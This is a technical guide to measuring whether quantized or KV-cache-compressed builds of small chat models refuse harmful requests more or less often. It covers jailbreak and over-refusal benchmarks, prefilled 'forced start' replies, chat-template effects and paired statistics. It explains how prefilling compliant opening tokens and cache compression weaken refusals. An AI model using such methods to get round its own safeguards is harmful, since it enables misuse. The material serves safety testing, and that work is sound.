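| Prompts | What the figure counts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
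| Plain harmful requests | compliance | +2.7 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| The same requests, forced start | compliance | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | compliance | +3.2 | −5.0 | +3.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | compliance | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| XSTest, harmless | refusal | −6.4 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | refusal | −1.0 | +5.7 | −8.6 |

Several of the smaller figures could be due to chance, but no single row would have fairly represented all three builds.

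### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

Plain harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench or the similar set of 562 that Kaya used, ask openly for something the model should decline. They test the minimum expected of a build, which is that it still refuses undisguised requests. The original models already refused nearly all of Kaya's requests (Qwen3-4B complied with 0.4%, Qwen2.5-3B with 1.6% and Llama-3.2-3B with 6.4%). Someone testing with AdvBench alone would notice a collapse of refusal but could easily miss a smaller change in either direction.

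WildJailbreak contains requests that use disguises people have tried on real chatbots. Kaya used 400 of them for the main test. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0%, so the rate could rise or fall noticeably after quantization. The 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. Some of these prompts are fairly mild, so not every compliant reply would be dangerous.

WildJailbreak also has 210 harmless requests written in the same style, which test for over-refusal. The 4-bit Llama refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original. Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory, but it adds only 210 prompts to the test.

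SORRY-Bench presents its harmful questions in a basic wording and in several rewrites, so a tester can separate the effect of the question from the effect of its wording. Kaya used 120 questions and found no sign that rewording changed the effect of quantization, but the uncertainty ranges were more than ten points wide, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. SORRY-Bench was more useful for checking the WildJailbreak results. The 4-bit Llama became less compliant on both, though the drop on SORRY-Bench was only half as large. Like AdvBench, SORRY-Bench can't show whether a build that refuses more harmful questions also refuses more harmless ones.

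Testers should also hold back some prompts for the main test. Kaya first tried 200 WildJailbreak prompts, on which the 4-bit Qwen3-4B was 10.0 points more compliant than the original. On the 400 prompts held back, the difference was 3.8 points. Testers who try several sets and report the one with the largest change will usually exaggerate the change.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that a careless reader might take for harmful ones. A model that has become more willing in general will do better on XSTest, so a lower refusal rate does not show an improvement by itself. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 19.6% of the prompts, down from 26.0%, but this build also carried out more plain harmful requests, with and without a forced start.

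XSTest also missed changes in the other two models. On jailbreak-style requests, Llama's refusals rose and Qwen3-4B's fell by 8.6 points, while neither model's XSTest rate moved by more than 1.2 points. The two sets are small, so it makes sense to run both.

### The languages that users write in

All of those figures come from English prompts, so they don't show how a build responds in other languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ and GPTQ builds of Gemma-7B gave about as many safe replies as the original model to the English prompts in the MultiJail test, but this doesn't show how the same builds would respond in Korean. Kadadekar's audit did not cover other languages or attacks spread over several conversation turns.

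An application with users in Korea needs both harmful and harmless test prompts in Korean. A fluent speaker should check the translations, because the model may refuse a clumsy translation more or less often than the English original. The speaker should also read some of the replies. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes compressed copies of Qwen3-30B that began a sentence in untranslated English and then continued in the language the user had asked for. These copies were compressed by removing or merging parts of the network, so quantized models may not have the same fault. If they do, a judge model that looks only for harmful content could miss it.

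### Supplying the start of the reply

A refusal is often visible in the first few words of a model's reply. With a *forced start*, the tester supplies the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. Kaya uses this condition because earlier research found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The test measures how much resistance remains once those tokens are fixed, including whether the model still refuses later in the reply.

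Supplying a few tokens makes differences easier to see when the original models refuse nearly everything. With no tokens supplied, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of the plain harmful requests and its 4-bit build with 4.3%, a gap of 2.7 percentage points. The rates were 10.9% and 17.6% with two tokens, and 18.0% and 24.2% with eight, a gap of more than six points in both cases.

The forced-start condition is a measurement tool, and its results should stay separate from the ordinary compliance rate. They don't estimate real misuse, because someone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly and doesn't need a forced start.

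Every build of a model also has to start its reply from the same supplied tokens. Kaya took each model's eight tokens from a copy of the original in which refusal had been suppressed, and gave them to every build of that model. Using a short generic opening instead reduced the measured shift in Qwen2.5-3B from 6.2 to 4.3 points, and produced no detectable shift on WildJailbreak prompts. Searching for refusal phrases doesn't work here because the supplied words occupy the place where such phrases usually appear, so the judge has to read the whole reply.

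### The exact file, in the software that will serve it

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) objects that developers evaluate a model at full precision and then apply the result to the compressed build. Testing one 4-bit file and releasing another is a smaller version of the same mistake. Kaya tested two builds of Qwen2.5-3B, both at 5.00 bits per weight. With a forced start, the mlx-lm build complied 4.1 points more often than its original, while the Q4_K_M build showed no significant shift.

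A tester can identify the exact file used by recording its SHA-256 hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. Comparing hashes later also shows whether the publisher has replaced the file under the same name.

The original model has to run in the same program as the compressed build. For a GGUF build, this means converting the original to a 16-bit GGUF file, as Kaya did. He also sent prompts to llama.cpp as token IDs instead of text, and checked that the server processed as many tokens as he sent. With these controls, moving the 16-bit originals from Apple's MLX software to llama.cpp changed the compliance rate by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and neither difference was significant. The choice of software need not matter much if the model receives exactly the same input. When two programs give very different refusal rates, the first thing to compare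 is the input each one sent to the model.

When inputs differ between runs, the cause is usually the chat template, even if every run uses one. Llama's template inserts the current date, so a test that runs over two days gives the model two different inputs unless the tester sets a fixed date. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. If one program adds it and another doesn't, the comparison mixes the effect of quantization with the effect of those instructions. Jiang, Xu and colleagues found that chat templates can also create a safety weakness, because the model has to follow a rigid format but users don't.

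The simplest precaution is to print the full token sequence for a few prompts in each program and compare the sequences before generating any replies. The test should also use the application's own system prompt, because a build that refuses reliably with a bare template may behave differently when the system prompt contains instructions to play a character or always be helpful.

Temperature 0 gives the cleanest comparison between two builds, but the application will probably use a higher temperature, which made individual decisions less stable in the tests by Prasad and Pal. The tester therefore also needs a second run with the application's settings and several replies to each prompt. A short rerun of the same weights at temperature 0 is also worthwhile, because any difference in the text means that something in the setup is adding noise. Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same weights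 for each of two models and got identical text every time.

### Replies cut short, and replies that don't end

A limit on reply length saves time but can cut off a reply before it is clear whether the model will refuse or comply. Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached the limit under a forced start. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and were cut off around the point where they started to comply. The label then depends on whether the judge counts the beginning of an answer as an answer. The judge's labels differed from Kaya's own on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

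Tripling the limit for 150 prompts raised Qwen2.5-3B's shift from 4.0 to 6.0 points and left Llama's at −10.7. The short limit evidently didn't cause either shift, though it may have made Qwen's look smaller.

A longer limit also exposes a build that fails to end its replies. A chat model ends its reply with a special marker that makes the software stop and wait for the user. Without the marker, generation continues, and the most likely continuation is another message from the user. With a limit of 512 tokens, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B generated such a message in 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, while the original model never did.

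The fault came from the rounded weights. When Kaya expanded them back into a 16-bit file, which didn't restore their original values, the model still invented a user message in 8.5% of replies. The MXFP4 builds of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B didn't have the fault, so neither the format nor small model size is enough to cause it.

This could give users an answer to a question they never asked. It can also spoil a safety test, because the judge may label the answer to the invented request instead of the real one. Some replies also contained the control markers. Kaya neutralised these before passing the text to the judge, because the judge is also a chat model and might treat them as part of its own conversation.

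Counting tokens is an easy way to find such failures. On an email-writing task in *Prune, Don't Merge*, one compressed copy of Qwen3-30B generated 11.4 million tokens, compared with 5.7 million for the original, and some answers reached the 32,000-token limit.

Chat format can fail in other ways. *Quantization Breaks the Format*, the study of GGUF builds by Park and colleagues (EMNLP 2026 industry track), found failures at two bits. According to Kaya, these were mostly in the smallest models, which is mildly reassuring about larger models and higher precision. However, the study used a forced start, and a build that recovers its refusal after a forced start could still fail to end its turn. Kaya's faulty build had three billion weights at 4.25 bits per weight, so a tester can't rule out format failures just because a build has about four bits.

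Broken output needs its own label in every part of the test. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, a version of Gemma-7B quantized with SmoothQuant gave no unsafe replies to the English prompts, but 99.8% of its replies were invalid. A test that counted only unsafe replies would have given it a perfect score.

### Compressing the conversation as well as the weights

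A program that serves a 4-bit model may compress something else too. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the *query*, with all the earlier keys, and uses the results to decide how much of each earlier value to take into account:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

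Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again.

The key-value cache grows with the conversation. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At 16 bits per number, one token takes 32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.2 GB. That is about as much as the 4-bit weights of a model with eight billion parameters. Serving programs therefore have an option to store the cache with fewer bits per number.

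Cache rounding is a setting in the serving program, not part of the model file. A tool rounds the weights once, but the serving program rounds the cache anew in every conversation, and an operator can turn this setting on after the file has passed every test.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested cache compression alone, keeping the weights of eleven models at 16 bits. They used 1,894 prompts, including 520 requests from AdvBench, 320 from the similar set HarmBench, and 541 prompts that test whether a model follows ordinary instructions. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance after the cache is compressed.

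With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, while its perplexity rose only 3%, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen almost no change. The 15.2% figure doesn't count prompts that the model refused only with the 4-bit cache, so the net loss could be somewhat smaller. The loss is unlikely to be mostly noise, though, because Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals under the same conditions.

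The cache precision at which models stopped refusing reliably differed greatly between them. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit one. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at four bits, but in its case the problem was visible in perplexity, which had already risen about 1,800-fold at six bits. Some of the damage was to the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and also complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

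Most of these results come from simulated compression, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with two of its 8-bit cache formats. E5M2 turned 30.3% of refusals into compliance and E4M3 turned 7.1%, compared with only 0.2% for simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels. The vLLM formats use several of their eight bits for a number's range, which leaves few for its precision, so the advice to prefer eight bits for weights doesn't apply to the cache.

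### Finding and repairing the damage from the cache

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on outliers. Each position in a key or value is a *channel*, and a few channels have a much wider range than the rest. Suppose one channel runs from −30 to 30 and another from −1 to 1. If both share one 4-bit scale, the levels are 4 apart and the two nearest to zero are −2 and 2, so values in the narrow channel keep only their sign. With its own scale, that channel's levels would be about 0.13 apart. Finer scales should therefore preserve the information behind a refusal if it is mostly in narrow channels, but should help much less if it is in the wide ones.

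Their diagnostic, *Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR), checks which is the case:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with a scale for each channel / refusals lost with one shared scale)

For Mistral-7B, compressing only the most sensitive layer's cache to three bits with a shared scale eliminated 34.2% of refusals. Using separate scales reduced this loss by 76.9% (the PCR), to about 7.9%.

The repair needs no retraining and takes about 35 minutes on a GPU:

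1. Compress the cache of one layer at a time, leaving the others at 16 bits, and count lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the largest loss is the critical one.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals by themselves. Four or more above 20% suggest that the damage is spread out.
3. Calculate the PCR at the critical layer. Twenty prompts are often enough, but models that lose few refusals need more.
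4. Choose the repair. If the PCR is below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, keep the most critical layer at 16 bits and give every 64 channels in the other layers their own scale. Above 70%, groups of 64 should be enough, unless many layers are affected, in which case use both measures.

| Model | Cache | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
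|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Groups of 64 | about 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Groups of 64 | about 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The results are impressive for Qwen and Gemma, but Mistral recovered only about half of what it had lost. The repairs also don't all follow from the rule. Yi-1.5-9B had a PCR of 50% and 33 sensitive layers out of 48, so its most critical layer should have stayed at 16 bits, but Xu and colleagues used groups of 64 alone. For Qwen, protecting the first two layers worked better than protecting the first four. The diagnostic is best used to pick a few repairs to try, with a full refusal test to choose between them.

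A system prompt is an unreliable substitute. With a 2-bit cache, instructions to be safe reduced Mistral-7B's losses by 35 points but increased Qwen-2.5-7B's by more than 10 points.

In eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, compressing the keys alone accounted for at least 76% of the damage. If the serving program has separate settings for keys and values, leaving the keys at 16 bits and compressing only the values may be worth trying, though it would save less memory. For a small model and short conversations, the easiest solution is not to compress the cache.

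None of these experiments combined a compressed cache with 4-bit weights. The two errors might add up, partly cancel or make each other worse, so an operator who wants both needs to test them together. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou conclude in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that a model's vulnerability depends more on its post-training than on its architecture. If they are right, an operator can't assume that a model's results hold for a fine-tuned version of it.

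### A test specification for a small 4-bit chat model

This specification assumes a model with up to about eight billion weights. The English prompts require 2,220 replies per build, or 6,660 for the three builds, before any repeats. That is manageable on modest hardware, since Kaya's whole study took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| File | The exact 4-bit file for release. Record its SHA-256 hash, bits per weight, and the tool, version and settings that produced it. |
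| Comparisons | The 16-bit original and an 8-bit build, in the same version of the same software. |
| Input | The model's own chat template with a fixed date, and the application's system prompt. Compare the token sequences for ten prompts before starting. |
| Cache | 16-bit for all three builds. If the application will compress the cache, run the 4-bit build again with that setting. |
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench, 520 prompts. |
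| Forced start | The same 520 prompts with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, identical for every build. Report separately. |
| Disguised harmful requests | 400 harmful WildJailbreak prompts that played no part in choosing the build. |
| Second set of harmful requests | 120 SORRY-Bench questions in their basic wording. |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | XSTest's 250 safe prompts and WildJailbreak's 210 harmless ones. |
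| Ordinary requests | 200 everyday prompts, to find invented user messages, endless replies and nonsense. |
| Other languages | At least 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each language the application supports. A fluent speaker checks the prompts and a sample of replies. |
| Sampling | One reply per prompt at temperature 0. Then repeat WildJailbreak and XSTest with the application's settings, five replies per prompt. |
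| Reply length | 512 tokens, or the application's limit if that is longer. Record how many replies reach it. |
| Labels | Complied, partly complied, refused, or broken. Mark invented user messages separately, and hide from the judge which build wrote each reply. |
| Results | One rate per build for each prompt set and language, with no overall average. |

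## Deciding whether refusal has changed

A finished test run has two labelled replies to every prompt, one from the original and one from the build. For the default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, the 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya held back for testing fall into four groups:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original complied** | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| **Original did not** | 13 | 207 | 220 |
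| **Total** | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The 333 prompts with matching labels add nothing to the difference between the two rates. The original alone complied with 54 of the other 67, and the build alone complied with 13. The shift is (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.3 percentage points, and the churn is 67 / 400 = 17%.

### Comparing the builds prompt by prompt

Comparing the two builds prompt by prompt can detect a smaller change than comparing 45.0% with 34.8% as if the rates came from unrelated sets of prompts. The unpaired comparison is valid but less sensitive. A compliance rate depends heavily on which prompts are in the set, and most of that variation cancels out in a paired comparison because both builds answered the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question for this reason. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the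 example of a test with 164 programming problems, about half of which a model solves. Two models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison, but only by about 8 in a paired one.

The gain was larger for Llama. Each prompt contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the shift, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the shift, is:

standard error = √((churn − shift²) / n) = √((0.1675 − 0.0105) / 400) = 0.0198

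The standard error is about 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured shift, from −14.1 to −6.4. Kaya's interval, −14.0 to −6.2, comes from a *bootstrap*, in which a program draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the shift. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Without the pairing, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and reducing it to 2.0 would take about three times as many prompts.

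### Labels that change while the rate stays put

A build can change many labels without becoming more or less compliant overall, so a churn of 17% does not by itself show a shift in compliance. Kaya's 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. With a forced start, they still changed the label on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. Their compliance rates changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, respectively, and all three intervals included zero.

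Even at temperature 0, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the reply then differs. If the original reply was borderline between refusing and complying, the new one can do either.

Two 4-bit builds show why churn is a poor measure of damage. On the 562 forced-start prompts, Llama's build changed 104 labels, 52 in each direction, so its shift was zero. Qwen2.5-3B's build changed 101 labels, 68 towards compliance and 33 away from it, so its shift was (68 − 33) / 562 = +6.2 points, with an interval from +2.8 to +9.8.

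The 8-bit build also serves as a check on the test. If its refusal behaviour changes as much as the 4-bit build's, the tester should suspect the template, the software or the judge before 4-bit rounding. Rerunning the original model couldn't show how much results normally vary in Kaya's setup, because the same weights gave identical text each time.

Other setups are less repeatable. In *The Instability of Safety*, five runs at temperature 0 in vLLM gave identical text for 73.4% of 876 harmful prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Across the four models tested, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs. Some of those changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five replies were identical.

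On a server like that, it makes sense to run the original model twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, points out that the true difference between two samples from one model is zero, no matter how biased the judge is. A clear measured difference between the two runs therefore means the test is faulty.

Label changes are even more common with random sampling. Under a forced start at temperature 0.7, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for the original and the 4-bit build. In that setting, the build behaved much like another run of the original.

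### Could chance produce a split of 54 to 13?

If quantization had no overall effect on compliance, each changed label would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the changed labels did. With n changed labels, of which k went in the less common direction:

p = 2 × (C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)) / 2ⁿ

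Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For n = 67 and k = 13, p is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in two million, so chance is not a credible explanation for Llama's drop.

A smaller example makes the calculation easier to follow. On the 210 harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, 22 labels changed between the original Llama and its 4-bit build. Seventeen became refusals and five stopped being refusals. The six terms from C(22,0) to C(22,5) add up to 35,443, and 2²² is 4,194,304, so p = 2 × 35,443 / 4,194,304 = 0.017. This result is significant on its own at the usual 5% threshold.

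The exact test is stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a 5% threshold, it gave a false alarm about 2% of the time on average. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the harmless prompts, the mid-p version lowers p from 0.017 to 0.011.

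The choice of version makes no practical difference to a result like 54 against 13, but it could decide the outcome for a language with only 100 test prompts. Mid-p seems better when the main danger is missing a loss of refusal. The tester should pick one version before seeing the results.

### Several comparisons at once

A full test makes many comparisons, and each can produce a false alarm. With six independent comparisons and no real changes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 26%.

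Kaya uses the *Holm correction*. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. The three smallest p-values from Kaya's six comparisons on XSTest's safe prompts were 0.014, 0.04 and 0.081. Multiplying them by six, five and four gives roughly 0.08, 0.20 and 0.32, so none is significant after correction. The 6.4-point drop in Qwen2.5-3B's over-refusal, which had the smallest p-value, is therefore only suggestive.

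In llama.cpp, the 8-bit (Q8_0) build of Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 points less compliant than the original (p = 0.027), but correcting for four comparisons raised p to 0.11. The 8-bit build made with mlx-lm showed no significant shift on the same prompts. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the Q8_0 result, but its interval included drops as large as 5.0 points, so it isn't strong evidence that compliance stayed the same.

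Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss. Naming one or two main comparisons before the run means they don't have to meet a stricter threshold because of a dozen less important ones. A result that is significant only before correction is a reason to collect more data, especially when the compressed model seems to be refusing less.

Combining several models into one test can hide a shift in one of them. Across Kaya's three models with a forced start, 138 labels changed towards compliance and 112 away from it (p = 0.11), so the pooled result would have hidden Qwen2.5-3B's shift.

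### Showing that a build is equivalent

A result can be non-significant because the build barely changed or because the test was too small to detect a change. An *equivalence test* separates these cases by requiring evidence that the shift is smaller than some margin. Kaya's margin is 5 points, so a build passes if the whole 90% interval for its shift lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% chance of error.

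| Build and prompts | Shift | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B 4-bit, jailbreaks | −10.3 | 95%: −14.0 to −6.2 | Changed |
| Llama-3.2-3B 8-bit, jailbreaks | −1.3 | 95%: −3.8 to +1.0 | Equivalent |
| Llama-3.2-3B Q4_K_M, jailbreaks | +2.5 | 95%: −0.8 to +6.0 | Not enough data |
| Llama-3.2-3B 4-bit, forced start | 0.0 | 90%: −3.0 to +3.0 | Equivalent |
| Qwen2.5-3B 4-bit, forced start | +6.2 | 95%: +2.8 to +9.8 | Changed |
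| Qwen2.5-3B Q4_K_M, forced start | −1.2 | 95%: −4.4 to +2.1 | Equivalent |
| Qwen3-4B 4-bit, forced start | −1.6 | 90%: −3.6 to +0.4 | Equivalent |
| Qwen3-4B 4-bit, jailbreaks | +3.8 | 95%: +0.2 to +7.5 | Not enough data |

A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% one, so any build whose 95% interval fits inside the margin also passes. The Q4_K_M build of Llama narrowly fails because its 90% interval, roughly converted from the 95% interval, would reach about +5.4. Kaya found no significant shift in this build, which is good evidence against a large change but doesn't establish equivalence within 5 points. Kadadekar found that Q4_K_M changed judged refusal by less than 3 points but ran no formal equivalence test, so that finding has a similar limit.

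Qwen3-4B had no significant shift after correction in either setting. With a forced start, its 4-bit build was equivalent to the original, but the jailbreak result is unresolved. Two secondary results suggest that the 4-bit build refuses less. It complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, with an interval from +1.8 to +6.0. Among the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, it stopped refusing 21 and started refusing three. Overall, the evidence favours a real change but is too weak to establish its size on jailbreaks.

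The margin has to suit the original model's compliance rate. On plain harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 9 of 562 prompts to 24, a shift of +2.7 points with an interval from +1.2 to +4.3. The shift is statistically significant but within the 5-point margin, so a tester who applied that margin mechanically would approve a build that complies with nearly three times as many of these requests as the original. A margin of 1 or 2 points would be more sensible for prompts that the original almost always refuses.

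A finding of equivalence also applies only to what the test measured. Kaplan found a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B equivalent to its original in answer quality, within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but that result provides no evidence about refusal.

### How many prompts are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a shift of a given size. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a simple rule: a test has 80% power to detect a change of 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at 5%, and 0.84, for 80% power. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of prompts:

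n = 2.8² × (churn − shift²) / shift²

To detect a shift of 5 points at 17% churn, a paired test needs n = 7.84 × (0.17 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 = 525 prompts. An unpaired test of two builds that each comply about 45% of the time would need 7.84 × 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.0025 = 1,552 prompts per build. Raising the power of the paired test to 90% takes about 700 prompts, which may be worthwhile if missing a dangerous build would have serious consequences.

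The same formula gives the smallest shift that each part of the test specification in the previous section can reliably detect. The churn figures are assumptions, based on Kaya's results where those are available.

| Prompts | Number | Assumed churn | Smallest shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 520 | 3.5% | 2.3 points |
| The same requests, forced start | 520 | 18% | 5.2 points |
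| WildJailbreak, harmful | 400 | 17% | 5.7 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 120 | 17% | 10.2 points |
| XSTest, safe | 250 | 15% | 6.8 points |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 210 | 10% | 6.0 points |
| One other language, harmful | 100 | 17% | 11.1 points |

A hundred prompts in Korean can therefore reveal a serious failure but not a modest one. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the figures in the table.

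Showing equivalence can take even more data. With 400 prompts and 17% churn, the 90% interval extends 3.4 points in each direction. A build therefore passes a 5-point margin only if its measured shift is below about 1.6 points. A build with no true shift would pass only a little more than half the time. About 580 prompts would raise that chance to 80%.

When a test uses the application's own temperature, sampling several replies per prompt also helps. In Wang's programming example, averaging over repeated answers reduced the detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging reduces the noise from random sampling but doesn't add prompts. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole prompts and keep each prompt's replies together, because five replies to each of 400 prompts are not 2,000 independent results. At high temperatures, a single reply is also a poor guide to how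 the model usually responds to a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, one reply from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label of five replies for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, but for 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

Testers can use the Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) instead of programming the statistics themselves. The library takes a table with one row per test item and provides paired tests, intervals, power calculations and corrections for multiple comparisons.

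### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume the labels are correct. Keyword matching, which searches responses for refusal phrases, is the least reliable way to label them. In Kadadekar's audit, keyword matching and a judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for the same Mistral-7B build.

Judge models do better, but high agreement between two judges can be misleading when most replies are refusals. The two judges compared in *The Instability of Safety* gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, but one counted 8.3% of the replies as full compliance and the other 5.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Labels from different judges therefore can't be mixed in one comparison.

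A judge's random mistakes are usually a small part of the noise. In Kaplan's experiments on drift, they accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because no number of extra prompts removes them. If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both builds:

measured shift = (share of compliant replies caught − share of other replies wrongly flagged) × true shift

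Kaya's judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies harmful, while Kaya's own labels put the figure at 38.3%. Kaya agreed with about 89% of the judge's harmful labels. Together, these figures imply that the judge caught roughly half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. At those error rates, the judge's measured shift of +6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14 points.

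Llama Guard, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, and the human labels both gave Qwen2.5-3B a larger shift than Kaya's main judge did:

| Shift of the 4-bit build, forced start | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Kaya's main judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| By Llama Guard | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| By human labels | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

The human estimate of +19.4 has a wide interval, from +6.0 to +33.4, because Kaya read only some of the replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, he labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's two labels differed. In 34 of these, only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and in 9, only the original's was. He also labelled 25 of the 68 pairs that the judge called harmful on both sides, and 25 of the 393 that it called harmless on both sides. Each of these last 25 pairs represents almost 16 prompts, so changing one label can move the estimate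 by 2.8 points.

The 101 pairs contribute only (34 − 9) / 562 = +4.4 points. Most of the rest probably comes from a few pairs in which the judge missed a harmful reply. The direction of the shift is well supported because all three sources show the same direction, but +19.4 points is too uncertain to quote as its size.

Much of the gap probably comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off, because Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to provide harmful content, but the judge often didn't. If one build's replies reach the limit more often than the other's, the judge's error rates will differ between them, and the simple formula will no longer hold.

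A judge that misses harm makes real shifts look smaller, so it also makes builds more likely to look equivalent when they aren't. The forced-start equivalence results for Llama and Qwen3-4B depend on the judge's labels. The estimates from human labels are small for both models, but their 90% intervals (−9.1 to +10.7 for Llama and −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen3-4B) are too wide to confirm equivalence. Llama's 10.3-point drop on jailbreaks has no human labels, but the 7.2-point drop found by Llama Guard and the smaller drop on SORRY-Bench support it.

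A person should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels before anyone accepts an equivalence result. Kaya did this well by labelling every pair on which the judge's labels differed, plus a random sample of the others, without knowing which build wrote which reply. The sample of pairs that the judge considers harmless should be larger than Kaya's 25. With 100, each sampled pair would have moved Kaya's estimate by 0.7 points instead of 2.8. Kaya was the only annotator, and a second one would show how much the labels depend on one person's judgement.

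A small sample of human labels can also correct the judge's rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few replies labelled by both people and a judge with many labelled only by the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's error rates to test whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit.

### Did Llama become better at recognising harm?

Llama's drop in compliance would be an improvement if the 4-bit build refused only more harmful requests. On jailbreak-style prompts, it also refused more harmless ones:

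| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4-bit build | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts not fulfilled | 55.0% | 65.2% | +10.3 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 9.5% | 15.2% | +5.7 |

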